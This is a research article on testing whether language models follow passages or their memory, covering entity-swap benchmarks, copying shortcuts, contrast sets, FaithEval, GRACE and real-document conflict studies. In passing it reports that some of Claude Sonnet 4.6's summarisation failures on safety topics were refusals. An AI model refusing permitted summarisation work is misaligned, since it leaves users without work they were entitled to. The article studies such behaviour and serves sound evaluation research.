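| Who won the Bay of Pigs? | New Amsterdam | Pass | Amsterdam |
| Who won the American League? | Hodgson, the Yankees | Pass | the astros |
| Where did Abby go to college? | Canberra, Georgia State | Pass | georgia state university |
| How many farmers are in the USA? | 1000 sq metres, 757,900 | Pass | 757,900 |
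| What does El Pollo Loco mean? | Chile | Pass | the oiled bird |
| What is east of the Jordan River? | His Airness River | Fail, since the key is "His Airness" | al-qurnah |

These items can't show how often the rule would pass in general, because the researchers chose them to illustrate odd answers and shortened the passages, which completed most of the rule's first step. But the farmers item shows that a pass can mean very little. "1000 sq metres" is not a number of farmers, and the rule passes only because it doesn't check for that.

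### How far the rule could get on full passages

The rule can succeed only if its first step picks a sentence that contains the answer. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) measured how often the sentence sharing the most words with the question contained the answer. The figure was 76.3% for SQuAD, 46.3% for NewsQA and 20.5% for TriviaQA. NewsQA is the news dataset that Longpre and colleagues used, and other researchers have made swapped passages from TriviaQA. The study didn't cover Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Swap.

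The rule's real scores would be lower than these limits. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported an F1 score of 20% for a simple baseline and 86.8% for people. Training helps a lot. Weissenborn and colleagues trained a model built around their rule that ignored word order, and it scored 56.2 on SQuAD and 37.6 on NewsQA. A rule this simple therefore probably can't explain a score of 90% on long news articles, but it might explain much of a score on short passages.

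The usual filter keeps only the items answered correctly before the swap, which can hide the rule's weakness. The swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so the rule will nearly always return the substitute wherever it had returned the original. Suppose the rule is right on 400 of 1,000 original passages. The filter keeps those 400, and the rule passes almost all of them after the swap. It scores near 100%, with a memorization ratio of zero, although it failed on the other 600 passages. A tester should therefore run the rule on the items kept for the model under test, not on a set filtered for the rule itself.

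### Other cues

A passage can give away its answer in other ways, so it makes sense to try several rules:

- **The most repeated name.** *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset, came with a baseline that returned the most frequent candidate and another that first excluded candidates in the question. An entity swap replaces every mention of the answer, so an answer that was frequent before the swap stays frequent.
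- **The first or last name of the right type.** This needs only the question's first words. Sugawara and colleagues gave a trained reader just the first two words of each NewsQA question, and it still gave exactly the right answer 19.4% of the time, against 40.2% with the full question.
- **The name closest to the question's words.** *Quasar* also has a baseline that adds up these distances for each candidate.
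- **The most surprising name.** A swap often puts a name where it doesn't belong, such as Mary Quant's at the gates of heaven. A program can find such a name without seeing the question at all.

The last rule picks the name whose first token has the highest surprisal under a language model, measured where the name first appears. The tester should run this rule on the original passages too. If it finds the answer in 15% of the original passages and 60% of the swapped ones, the swap has made the answer easier to find by surprisal alone.

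It isn't clear whether models are more likely to copy unusual names. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* found that Pythia and GPT-2 models were more likely to repeat a false capital if it was a rarely mentioned city, such as Palikir, than a common one, such as Beijing. But T5 was more likely to give a substitute if that person was famous. The models, training and prompts differed between the two results.

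A baseline without the passage is less useful here, because a model that sees only the question is unlikely to answer "Taiwan". This is a strength of the entity swap: it is hard to pass without using the passage. The exception is a question with few possible answers, such as which continent Kyiv is in. A model that guessed at random among the six wrong continents would give the substitute about one time in six.

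### A reader that could only copy

In Longpre and colleagues' study, the reader that could only select a stretch of the passage comes closest to testing pure copying. Its memorization ratio was negligible, which would usually count as excellent faithfulness, yet it gave "other" answers on at least 15% of the items it had previously answered correctly, and on 27% of the news items.

Of the 40 such answers that the researchers examined, 10 were variants of the substitute, and so right or nearly right, 26 were unrelated pieces of the passage, and four were variants of the original answer. If those proportions hold for both kinds of question, the reader returned an unrelated piece on at least 10% of items and on about 18% of news items. Since the reader could only copy, the swap must have left traces of the original answer in the four passages where it returned a variant of that answer.

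So copying is not enough to pass every item, because the reader also has to choose the right piece of text. The memorization ratio does not measure that choice.

The errors also suggest that memory can affect an answer without supplying it. The reader picked the right stretch of text before the swap but often picked something else afterward, although only the name had changed. It must have been using the name as a clue, as well as the words around it. It may have learned to associate Germany with World War I, which would make Taiwan a less likely answer. Longpre and colleagues suggest more simply that the conflict made the model less certain.

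### Copying and recall inside the model

Researchers have also looked for copying in the models' internal calculations. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* used prompts that call London the capital of Poland and then ask for Poland's capital. Each attention head adds something to the score of every possible next word. For each head, the researchers calculated

head's preference = its contribution to "London" − its contribution to "Warsaw"

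A positive value means that the head favours the city in the prompt, and a negative value means that it favours the remembered one.

One of Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads strongly pushed the model towards answering with remembered capitals. The researchers multiplied that head's output by −0.7, which reversed and slightly weakened its effect. Across 62,992 prompts, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%. This change would greatly raise the model's faithfulness score on an entity-swap test, although nothing suggests that it made the model better at understanding passages. Training a model to copy could also raise its score without improving its understanding.

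The effect didn't carry over to other kinds of fact. The head mostly promoted geographical words. When the researchers made the same change on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false name a higher probability than the true one on 96% of 10,000 items. Two attention heads countered this by using the false name in the prompt to lower that name's score, but they did little to raise the true name's score. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false name by five increased the share of items on which the true name scored higher from 4% to about 50%.

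If larger models work the same way, an original answer may mean that something suppressed copying, not that the model recalled the fact especially strongly. Later work weakens the idea that these heads protect true facts. Campregher and colleagues found that the heads also suppress true statements. When they repeated the intervention on Pythia-6.9B using prompts without hints, the share of true answers rose only from about 30% to about 40%, compared with 50% in the original study.

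Fouilhé and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model can copy without reading. They changed the false statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London" and measured how often Pythia models still preferred London to Warsaw:

| Pythia model | Preferred the named city after "is London" (%) | Preferred it after "is not London" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 96 | 97 |
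| 1 billion | 84 | 68 |
| 2.8 billion | 29 | 9 |
| 12 billion | 51 | 9 |

On an ordinary swap, the smallest model would look the most faithful of the four. But it chose London just as often when the prompt denied that London was the capital. The largest model usually took account of the "not", but did so less reliably when 128 tokens of text about plant cells separated the statement from the question. It then chose the denied city 26% of the time, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model did so 64% of the time.

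These figures come from models released in 2023 and a comparison of only two answers. Fouilhé and colleagues don't report these rates for the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, which may handle "not" much better.

They did test whether other effects hold across models, and several don't. The plant-cell text made Pythia-2.8B follow the false statement 63.8 points more often, but made Qwen3-4B follow it 28.2 points less often and one Ministral-3 model 38.8 points less often. They also cite a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong, which found that heads favouring the context and heads favouring memory can swap roles after a slight change in the conflict. The evidence therefore shows that copying can decide the result on some simple prompts, but it doesn't identify a fixed copying mechanism that would explain current models' scores on ordinary passages.

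### When copying the right name is reading

One reply is that a good reader also copies. The answer to the Taiwan question is a word in the passage, so any model that answers correctly has to repeat it. An operator may not care how a model picks the right name out of a document, as long as it does so reliably. If a refund policy contains only one number, a rule that returns that number gives customers the right answer.

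The reply works as long as the conspicuous name is also the answer. Suppose a shop's policy allows 14 days for clothes and 30 days for electronics, and a customer asks about headphones, which the policy doesn't name. A rule that returns the first number gives 14, but a reader who knows that headphones are electronics would answer 30. Weissenborn and colleagues found a similar mistake in their system. When asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, it gave the date of the record high, which was in the same sentence.

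When a passage denies the conspicuous answer, attributes it to someone who is wrong, or doesn't answer the question, a model that only copies names would also answer differently from one that reads the passage. Standard entity swaps rarely create such cases because they keep the structure of passages chosen for containing the answer. A high score can therefore support the claim that a model uses names from its documents, but it is weaker evidence that the model follows the documents' claims about those names.

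### Comparing the rule with the model

Longpre and colleagues report no score for a copying rule, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one for a current benchmark such as NQ-Swap or ConFiQA. Without such a score, nobody can tell how much of a model's score on these tests requires reading. A tester can easily compute one, since most of these rules need only a program that labels names.

The rule's overall score is useful, but it helps more to split the items by whether the rule passes them. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 swapped passages:

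| Items | Number | Model gives the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Rule passes | 700 | 679 (97%) |
| Rule fails | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 859 (86%) |

The 86% mostly reflects items that need no reading. The 60% is a better guide to what the model does when the simple rule fails, though another shortcut might still explain some of those passes. When Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI items in this way, one of the best inference models of the time scored 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

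A gap like this doesn't prove that the model uses the rule. The items where the rule fails may have longer passages or vaguer questions, which would make them harder even for a careful reader. Comparing the model's scores on the unedited versions of both groups can reveal some of this difference in difficulty, although the model may answer those from memory.

Deleting the items that the rule passes is also not enough, because it can create a new giveaway, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. If they removed every false hypothesis containing "no", the word would indicate that a hypothesis was not false. Similarly, if a tester dropped every passage whose first suitable name was the answer, a model could do better by never choosing the first suitable name. It is safer to keep those items and add versions in which the same name is equally conspicuous but is no longer the answer.

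## Adding matched items on which copying fails

To catch copying, a tester needs companion items in which the conspicuous name isn't the answer.

### Small edits that change the answer

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a dataset's creators also edit some of its test items by hand, making small changes that usually change the right answer. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set around the original.

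In one passage, a secret agent, Matt Helm, has to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed, and the answer is Helm. In the edited version, Helm has to stop Tung-Tze "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the answer becomes Tung-Tze. The names appear in the same order in both versions, so a rule that picks the first name gets the edited version wrong.

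The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had built them. Gardner and colleagues advise against using crowd workers, who may not understand what a dataset is meant to test. They also advise against checking a model's answers while editing, because this tailors the test to that model's quirks. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average. At that rate, editing 1,000 items would take about 17 to 50 hours.

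They scored models on the edited items alone and on whole groups. A model is consistent on a group only if it gets every item right, including the original.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistent groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
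| Quoref | Working out whom a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |

The first two score columns give accuracy for IMDb and BoolQ and F1 for the others. The models are long out of date, but the DROP results show how an edit can expose a shortcut. In the original data, questions about which event happened first usually followed the order of the passage. When the editors changed the order, the model's F1 score was 47.3, compared with 67.5 on items where they had added a reasoning step.

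Model scores may have fallen partly because the edited items are harder. On Quoref, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 95.2 on the original items and 88.4 on the edited ones, a drop nearly half as large as the model's. On the three other datasets they tried, their scores fell by at most three points.

### Why one swap is not enough

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes similar edits, collected mainly as training data. The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones, and negative ones as positive, changing no more than necessary. A small neural network trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on rewritten ones. Training on both kinds raised these scores to 81.5% and 92.0%. Training on such edits can teach a model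 the editors' habits, so Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of training.

An original passage and its swapped version also have different right answers, and they meet Gardner and colleagues' formal definition of a contrast set, which covers any sample of items close to the original. But the pair can expose only a model that gives the same answer to both, as a model relying on memory does. It can't expose copying, because the swap changes the conspicuous name and the right answer together, so a model that copies the name gets both items right.

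Models can answer entity-swap items by copying because the items are designed to be generated automatically. Gardner and colleagues found it hard to write programs that change an item's right answer, since a program usually has to be able to do the task to know the new answer. An entity swap avoids this problem by renaming the old answer, so neither the program nor a model that copies has to work out what the passage means.

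### Four items from one sentence

The World War I example needs a second country before it can yield a full group. The United States also declared war on Austria-Hungary, in December 1917, so the original passage can be:

"The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917 and on Austria-Hungary in December 1917."

The question is "On which country did the United States declare war in April 1917?" Every prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage, and to say "unknown" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The group has four items:

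- **Original:** the passage and question as above.
- **Swap:** "Taiwan" replaces "Germany" in the passage.
- **Other name:** the passage is the swapped one, but the question asks about December instead of April.
- **No answer:** the question is about April again, but the passage now reads "The United States signed a treaty with Taiwan in April 1917 and declared war on Austria-Hungary in December 1917."

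Suppose a copier always gives the first country in the passage that the question doesn't mention, and a recaller ignores the passage but has memorized both declarations of war.

| Item | Copier | Recaller | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Germany (right) | Germany (right) | Germany (right) |
| Swap | Taiwan (right) | Germany (wrong) | Taiwan (right) |
| Other name | Taiwan (wrong) | Austria-Hungary (right) | Austria-Hungary (right) |
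| No answer | Taiwan (wrong) | Germany (wrong) | Unknown (right) |

The ordinary test consists of the original and the swap, and the copier gets both right. The recaller gets the other-name item right because that part of the passage is still true. To make this item catch recall as well, a tester can replace Austria-Hungary with another country, such as Peru.

A different copying rule, one that picks the country closest to the month in the question, would answer "Austria-Hungary" to the December question and get the other-name item right. It would still answer "Taiwan" to the no-answer item and fail the group. But some rule that the tester hasn't thought of might pass all four items. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that it has one.

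### Scoring 100 groups

With 100 such groups, there are 400 items. Item accuracy is the number of right answers divided by 400, and group consistency is the number of groups with all four answers right, divided by 100. The middle columns of the table below show the number of right answers out of 100 for each kind of item.

| Model's behaviour | Original | Swap | Other name | No answer | Item accuracy | Group consistency |
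|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always recalls | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Reads 40 groups, copies in 60 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 70% | 40% |
| Reads 40 groups, recalls in 60 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 70% | 40% |
| Always reads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The model that reads in 40 groups and copies in 60 would score perfectly on an ordinary entity-swap test, with a memorization ratio of zero, but its group consistency is 40%. The model that recalls in 60 groups has the same item accuracy and consistency, so neither measure shows whether a model's fault is copying or recall. The tester should also report the score for each kind of item.

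Consistency also falls when a model makes occasional random mistakes. If it has a 95% chance of getting each item right, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right in only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of groups. Larger groups lower the figure further, so consistency scores from groups of different sizes aren't comparable. Consistency is also calculated from 100 groups rather than 400 items, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

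Some researchers instead score the difference in performance between matched items. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. One document in each pair makes a claim that models agree with, and the other makes a conflicting claim. Models summarised both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully, 32.3 percentage points lower than its rate for the agreeing ones. Many of its failures on safety topics were refusals.

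The gap in faithfulness between agreeing and conflicting documents can hide inconsistency because opposite errors cancel out. The model with the smallest gap (3.8 points) was faithful only to the agreeing document in 70 pairs and only to the conflicting one in 35, so it treated about 11% of the pairs inconsistently. The design also can't detect copying, since a model that repeated the main sentence of each document would have no gap.

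### Passages that leave out the answer

The closest thing to the no-answer item in research on knowledge conflicts is an experiment by Xie and colleagues. They took questions that a model had answered firmly from memory and supplied passages that a search program ranked highly but that were unrelated to the entities in the question. The models chose from a list of answers that included "Uncertain".

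| Model | Irrelevant passages | Remembered answer (%) | Irrelevant answer (%) | Uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 72.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 1 | 6.3 | 92.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 3 | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.7 |

A conflict test would not have revealed this difference. When Xie and colleagues gave the same models two passages that both supported a conflicting answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 2.6% for Llama 2-7B. By that measure Llama 2-7B was slightly more faithful, but its results on the irrelevant passages suggest that it would take an answer from almost any text.

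Models gave irrelevant answers less often when they also had relevant evidence. Given one passage supporting the remembered answer, one supporting the conflicting answer and one irrelevant passage, Llama 2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 2.6% of the time. This rose to 13.1% with three irrelevant passages, while ChatGPT's rate stayed at about 1%. Both models date from 2023, and the irrelevant passages were easier to reject than the treaty sentence, which has the right countries and the right month.

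Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, made harder items of this kind by having a language model rewrite passages from ten question-answering datasets to remove the evidence for the answer but keep the topic. In one item, the question is whether more people in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those figures only for 2015. Human annotators agreed with more than 98% of the rewritten items.

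The prompt told the 18 models to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if the information wasn't there. Their accuracy was still 13.6 to 68.4 points lower on the rewritten passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the originals and 7.4% on the rewritten versions, so it got both versions right in at most 7.4% of the pairs.

FaithEval has two other tasks. In the inconsistent task, two documents support different answers, and the model should reply "conflict". For example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. GPT-4 models averaged about 89% and Phi-3 models 5.8%. In the counterfactual task, a generated passage supports a false answer to a school science question. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without the passage, but with it, gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time.

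Ming and colleagues describe this as a sharp decline, but the two figures were scored against opposite answer keys, one true and one false. The 47.5% is still low for a model told to use only the passage, especially since people could find the intended answer about 95% of the time. But some items may give a model reason to reject the intended answer. In one item, the question is which statement best explains why a tree branch floats, and the intended answer is that wood is magnetic. That would be a poor explanation even if wood were magnetic, as the passage claims. For this task, the final check on each passage was only that it contained all the words of the false answer.

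Since the counterfactual task uses different questions from the other two, nobody can calculate group consistency across all three. Researchers also use the tasks separately. *Thomson* (2026) includes the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks because lawyers also have to deal with incomplete and contradictory material. Luo and colleagues reran only counterfactual items, on five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models accepted evidence from FaithEval less often than evidence from any other dataset in the study. On all the others, including Xie and colleagues' dataset, they usually adopted the passage's answer.

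Luo and colleagues also asked for a short justification, and about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Some models, especially Gemini and Qwen, mentioned it and still gave the passage's answer. An entity-swap test would count such a response as an ordinary pass, but it is better evidence of reading than a bare name is, because copying alone would not lead a model to mention a conflict.

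### One question with four contexts

Pham Van and Tran's GRACE benchmark comes closest to the four-item group. Its contexts are lists of Wikidata facts instead of prose. Each question has four contexts: one with the facts needed to answer it, one missing a necessary fact, one with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and one with both answers.

The right answer is always the true one, even when the context contradicts it. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. The table shows scores on 675 questions for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge as well as the context in two columns, and ruled this out in the other.

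| Context | Qwen, own knowledge allowed | Qwen, context only | Llama, own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.5 | 71.1 | 55.7 |
| Missing | 37.3 | 35.0 | 31.7 |
| Wrong | −63.9 | −66.7 | −19.1 |
| Both | 46.5 | 42.7 | 41.8 |

Under the passage-only norm, the −66.7 mostly reflects Qwen following the prompt, which told it to use only the context. The 35.0 is more troubling because that prompt also told Qwen to reply "insufficient" if the facts didn't contain the answer. If it had always done so when the fact was missing, it would have scored zero. Instead it gave many more true answers than wrong ones, so either it used its memory despite the instruction or the remaining facts still pointed to the answer.

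The two models failed in different ways on the wrong contexts. Even when they were allowed to use their own knowledge, on questions they could answer unaided, Qwen gave the true answer only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0%. Qwen usually gave a wrong answer instead (72.4% of the time), whereas Llama usually abstained (68.2%).

GRACE never changes the question, so it has no counterpart to the other-name item. Pham Van and Tran also report a score for each kind of context rather than group consistency.

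### The argument for a stated prior

Pham Van and Tran use GRACE to argue that no fixed rule for settling conflicts is best everywhere. Let π be the share of an operator's contexts that are right. The expected score of any fixed rule is then

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

This is a straight line when plotted against π. For Qwen with its own knowledge allowed, it rises from −63.9 when every context is wrong to 70.5 when every context is right. For Astute RAG, a method that gives more weight to the model's own knowledge, it rises from −8.4 to 40.1.

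| Share of right contexts (π) | Qwen, own knowledge allowed | Qwen with Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 15.9 |
| 0.9 | 57.1 | 35.3 |

The lines cross at about π = 0.65. Astute RAG is the better choice below that point, and the ordinary prompt above it. A system could switch between them if it were given π, but π cannot be determined from a single document. Pham Van and Tran conclude that the operator should state π as a prior, an estimate made before seeing the particular document.

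The strength of the disagreement between a model and its context can't replace this estimate. AdaCAD, another of the tested methods, pushes a model harder towards the context the more the context changes the model's predictions. On wrong contexts, the average push on Llama was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so the strength of the push barely depended on whether that answer was right.

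Pham Van and Tran's system takes π as an input and has the model write down what it remembers as separate notes. With π set to its true value, the system beat the best competing method by up to 26 points on mixtures of right and wrong contexts, and never scored significantly lower. The gain did not come from the prior alone, since removing the notes lowered the overall score by 21.7 points with Qwen. The system's confidence estimates did not transfer well to ClashEval, Wu and colleagues' set of altered documents. With Llama, it gave its chosen answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were.

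Instructing a model to answer only from the passage has the same effect as setting π to 1, which makes following the context the best policy.

### Shortcuts that the edits create

Companion items can contain their own giveaways. GRACE's program used "George Washington" as its default wrong answer and put that name into 101 of the 675 wrong contexts. One model's reasoning about the children of the musician Fela Kuti included a remark that there was no prominent George Washington among them and that the data might contain an error. Removing the affected items changed the overall score of Pham Van and Tran's system by less than one point, but a model trained on such data could learn never to answer "George Washington".

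Human edits also leave detectable traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained a BERT model to tell original film reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On their edited SNLI pairs, the same test did little or no better than always giving the most common label.

In the four-item group, the word "treaty" is an obvious clue to the answer. If it appears only in no-answer items, a model can learn to associate it with "unknown". A fifth item fixes this by keeping the treaty passage and asking which country the United States signed a treaty with in April 1917. The answer is "Taiwan", so the word no longer indicates a missing answer. Varying the edits from group to group also helps, as does running a classifier like the one Kaushik and colleagues used.

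The extra work is modest. A program can still make the swaps, which leaves two edits per group to do by hand, or three with the treaty question. At one to three minutes per edit, 100 groups of five would take about 5 to 15 hours.

### The right answer when the passage has none

The expected answer for the no-answer item depends on the instruction. FaithEval requires "unknown". Li, Rawat and colleagues proposed that a model given an irrelevant passage should give its own answer, which here is "Germany". The instruction can also change the expected answer for the swap. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, the model should abstain on the swap too.

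If the prompt allows the model to use its memory when the passage has no answer, the recaller gets three of the four items right instead of two. It still fails the swap, so its group consistency stays at zero. The copier still gets only two items right. Both therefore fail the group under either rule, provided that the prompt states the rule and the answer key matches it.

Stating the rule in the prompt can lower accuracy. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicting documents to prompts with ordinary passages, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. An instruction to say "unknown" could likewise make a model abstain when the passage contains the answer. To check for this, the tester can run the original items again without that instruction and count how many more the model gets right.

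## Repeating the test on real documents

When a real document contradicts a model's memory, the memory is often wrong. For example, a refund period may have changed since training, or the model may never have learned it. In an entity-swap test, by contrast, the memory is usually right and the passage is false. Researchers have therefore repeated the test on unedited documents.

### Starting from wrong answers

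Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, looked for questions that a model gets wrong and that a real passage answers correctly. They worked in three stages:

1. They asked each question without a passage and recorded the answer. Suppose a model says that the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873.
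2. They dropped the questions that the model had answered correctly. A second program then compared each remaining answer with the passage and removed those that the passage supported, such as answers that were only too broad.
3. They asked the question again with the passage, which says that Tesla contracted cholera. The model could give the passage's answer, keep its wrong answer or say something else.

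The questions came from six datasets, including Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. For Llama2-7B, 6,916 of 12,836 Natural Questions items survived the second stage. These are the results of the third stage for three of the models:

| Questions | Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer (%) | Mixtral-8x7B kept it (%) | GPT-3.5 kept it (%) | Llama2-7B gave the passage's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
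| Natural Questions | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 79.6 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.3 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 79.3 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 61.5 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 79.6 |

The three main models (the third was Mistral-7B) kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their wrong answers. GPT-3.5, which Kortukov and colleagues also tested, exceeded 6.2% only on TriviaQA.

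Scoring errors may account for part of the 12.0%. GPT-3.5 answered 6,947 of the 7,785 TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, and only 766 reached the third stage. If the scoring program had wrongly rejected even 1% of the correct answers, about 70 of them could have ended up among those 766, unless the second check caught them, and a model should keep a correct answer. When Kortukov and colleagues reran Llama2-7B with exact string matching and no second check, which lets more scoring errors through, the share of answers kept rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%.

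Llama2-7B and Mixtral each gave some other answer in about 21% of cases, far more often than they kept a wrong one. The researchers read about 100 such answers from Mixtral on Natural Questions and found that 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were correct. Only about a third were clear reading errors, such as misreading a table or picking the wrong part of the passage.

### When the passage also contains the wrong answer

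One question is about who the main performer was at "this year's halftime show". According to the passage, Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model answered "Beyoncé" both without the passage and with it.

Depending on the dataset, the passage contained Llama2-7B's wrong answer in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept that answer, compared with 5–28% of all its cases. On Natural Questions, the model was 8.8 percentage points more likely to keep its answer if the passage mentioned it. The group sizes imply rates of about 9.4% with a mention and 0.6% without. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias, meaning that a model's wrong answer interferes with its reading when that answer appears in the passage.

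Copying could produce some of the same pattern. A model that ignored its memory and sometimes copied the wrong name from the passage could answer "Beyoncé", and so seem to have kept its old answer, only if the passage mentioned her.

The researchers also ran two experiments in which they changed the text. In the first, they masked the wrong answer wherever it appeared in the passage, by replacing its first token with a space. In the second, they left the passage alone and added the wrong answer after it, following the words "Unrelated text". These are the results on Natural Questions:

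| Model | Measure | Original passage (%) | Wrong answer masked (%) | Wrong answer added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Kept wrong answer | 1.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama2-7B | Gave passage's answer | 79.6 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Kept wrong answer | 1.7 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Gave passage's answer | 76.9 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Kept wrong answer | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Gave passage's answer | 84.0 | 84.4 | 75.1 |

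Masking roughly halved how often the models kept their wrong answers, but it barely changed how often they answered correctly. When a wrong answer such as "Beyoncé" was masked, the models mostly made a different mistake. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that limited reading ability explains some of these failures, and the figures support this.

The added text had a much larger effect on Llama2-7B, even though it was labeled irrelevant. But the added name is also the last thing the model reads before the question, which makes it easy to copy. A useful control would replace it with a name that the model had never given as an answer. If Llama2-7B repeated that name as often, the 12.5% would reflect copying rather than memory. GPT-3.5's results suggest that the added text was also a general distraction. The model's share of right answers fell by 8.9 points, but the share of wrong answers it kept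 rose by only 1.6 points.

An entity swap can't reveal this kind of failure because it removes the model's remembered answer from the passage. Real documents often contain that answer, as when a page about a new chief executive names the previous one, which it usually will. Kortukov and colleagues checked questions whose answers change over time and found the remembered answer on 23–34% of the web pages that gave the current answer. In roughly half of those cases, the remembered answer was wrong.

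### Do swaps exaggerate stubbornness?

Longpre and colleagues' T5 readers gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on news questions. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.4% and 0.8%. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring conflicting documents is "not a significant practical problem". It is tempting to conclude as well that swapped text made the earlier models look stubborn, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

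| | Longpre and colleagues, 2021 | Kortukov and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | T5, trained on the question sets | Chat models, given a prompt |
| Remembered answer | Usually true | Wrong |
| Passage | Edited, usually false | Unedited, true |
| Instruction | None, since the model had learned the task | The best of 30 wordings for getting right answers |
| Scoring | Exact match | A program trained to recognise equivalent answers |

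Tighidet and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks that compare invented documents with a different set of factual ones, because a gap in scores may only mean that one set is harder.

Several of these differences, including the choice of questions, could produce a large gap even if the text itself had no effect. T5's memorization ratio was far higher on questions from its training set than on new questions with unfamiliar answers, even though the same program made all the swaps. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what the model knows, and Kortukov and colleagues removed every question their models could already answer.

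The instruction also matters. For most of the datasets, the chosen prompt included an instruction to answer by "extracting information directly from the context". A similar instruction roughly halved text-davinci-003's memorization ratio in Zhou and colleagues' study. The models matter too. Kortukov and colleagues cite work from 2023 that tested GPT-3 models with the kind of swap Longpre and colleagues used. The GPT-3 models kept their original answers less often than the earlier reader models had.

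The result also depends on the direction of the conflict. In Wu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus often kept its own answer when the document was false, but usually switched to the document's answer when the document was right. A test made up only of true corrections would have made the model look far more likely to follow documents.

One plausible explanation is that models have little confidence in their wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. But a result Augenstein describes fits this explanation less well. Her group's DynamicQA dataset contains facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Altered passages changed models' answers more easily for the facts that never change, even though one would expect models to be less sure of the other two kinds. So we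 can't safely assume that a model will drop an uncertain or outdated answer when a document contradicts it.

These results indicate that a high failure rate on swapped passages greatly overstates how often these models kept a wrong answer when given a true document. The results don't show that editing the text caused the difference.

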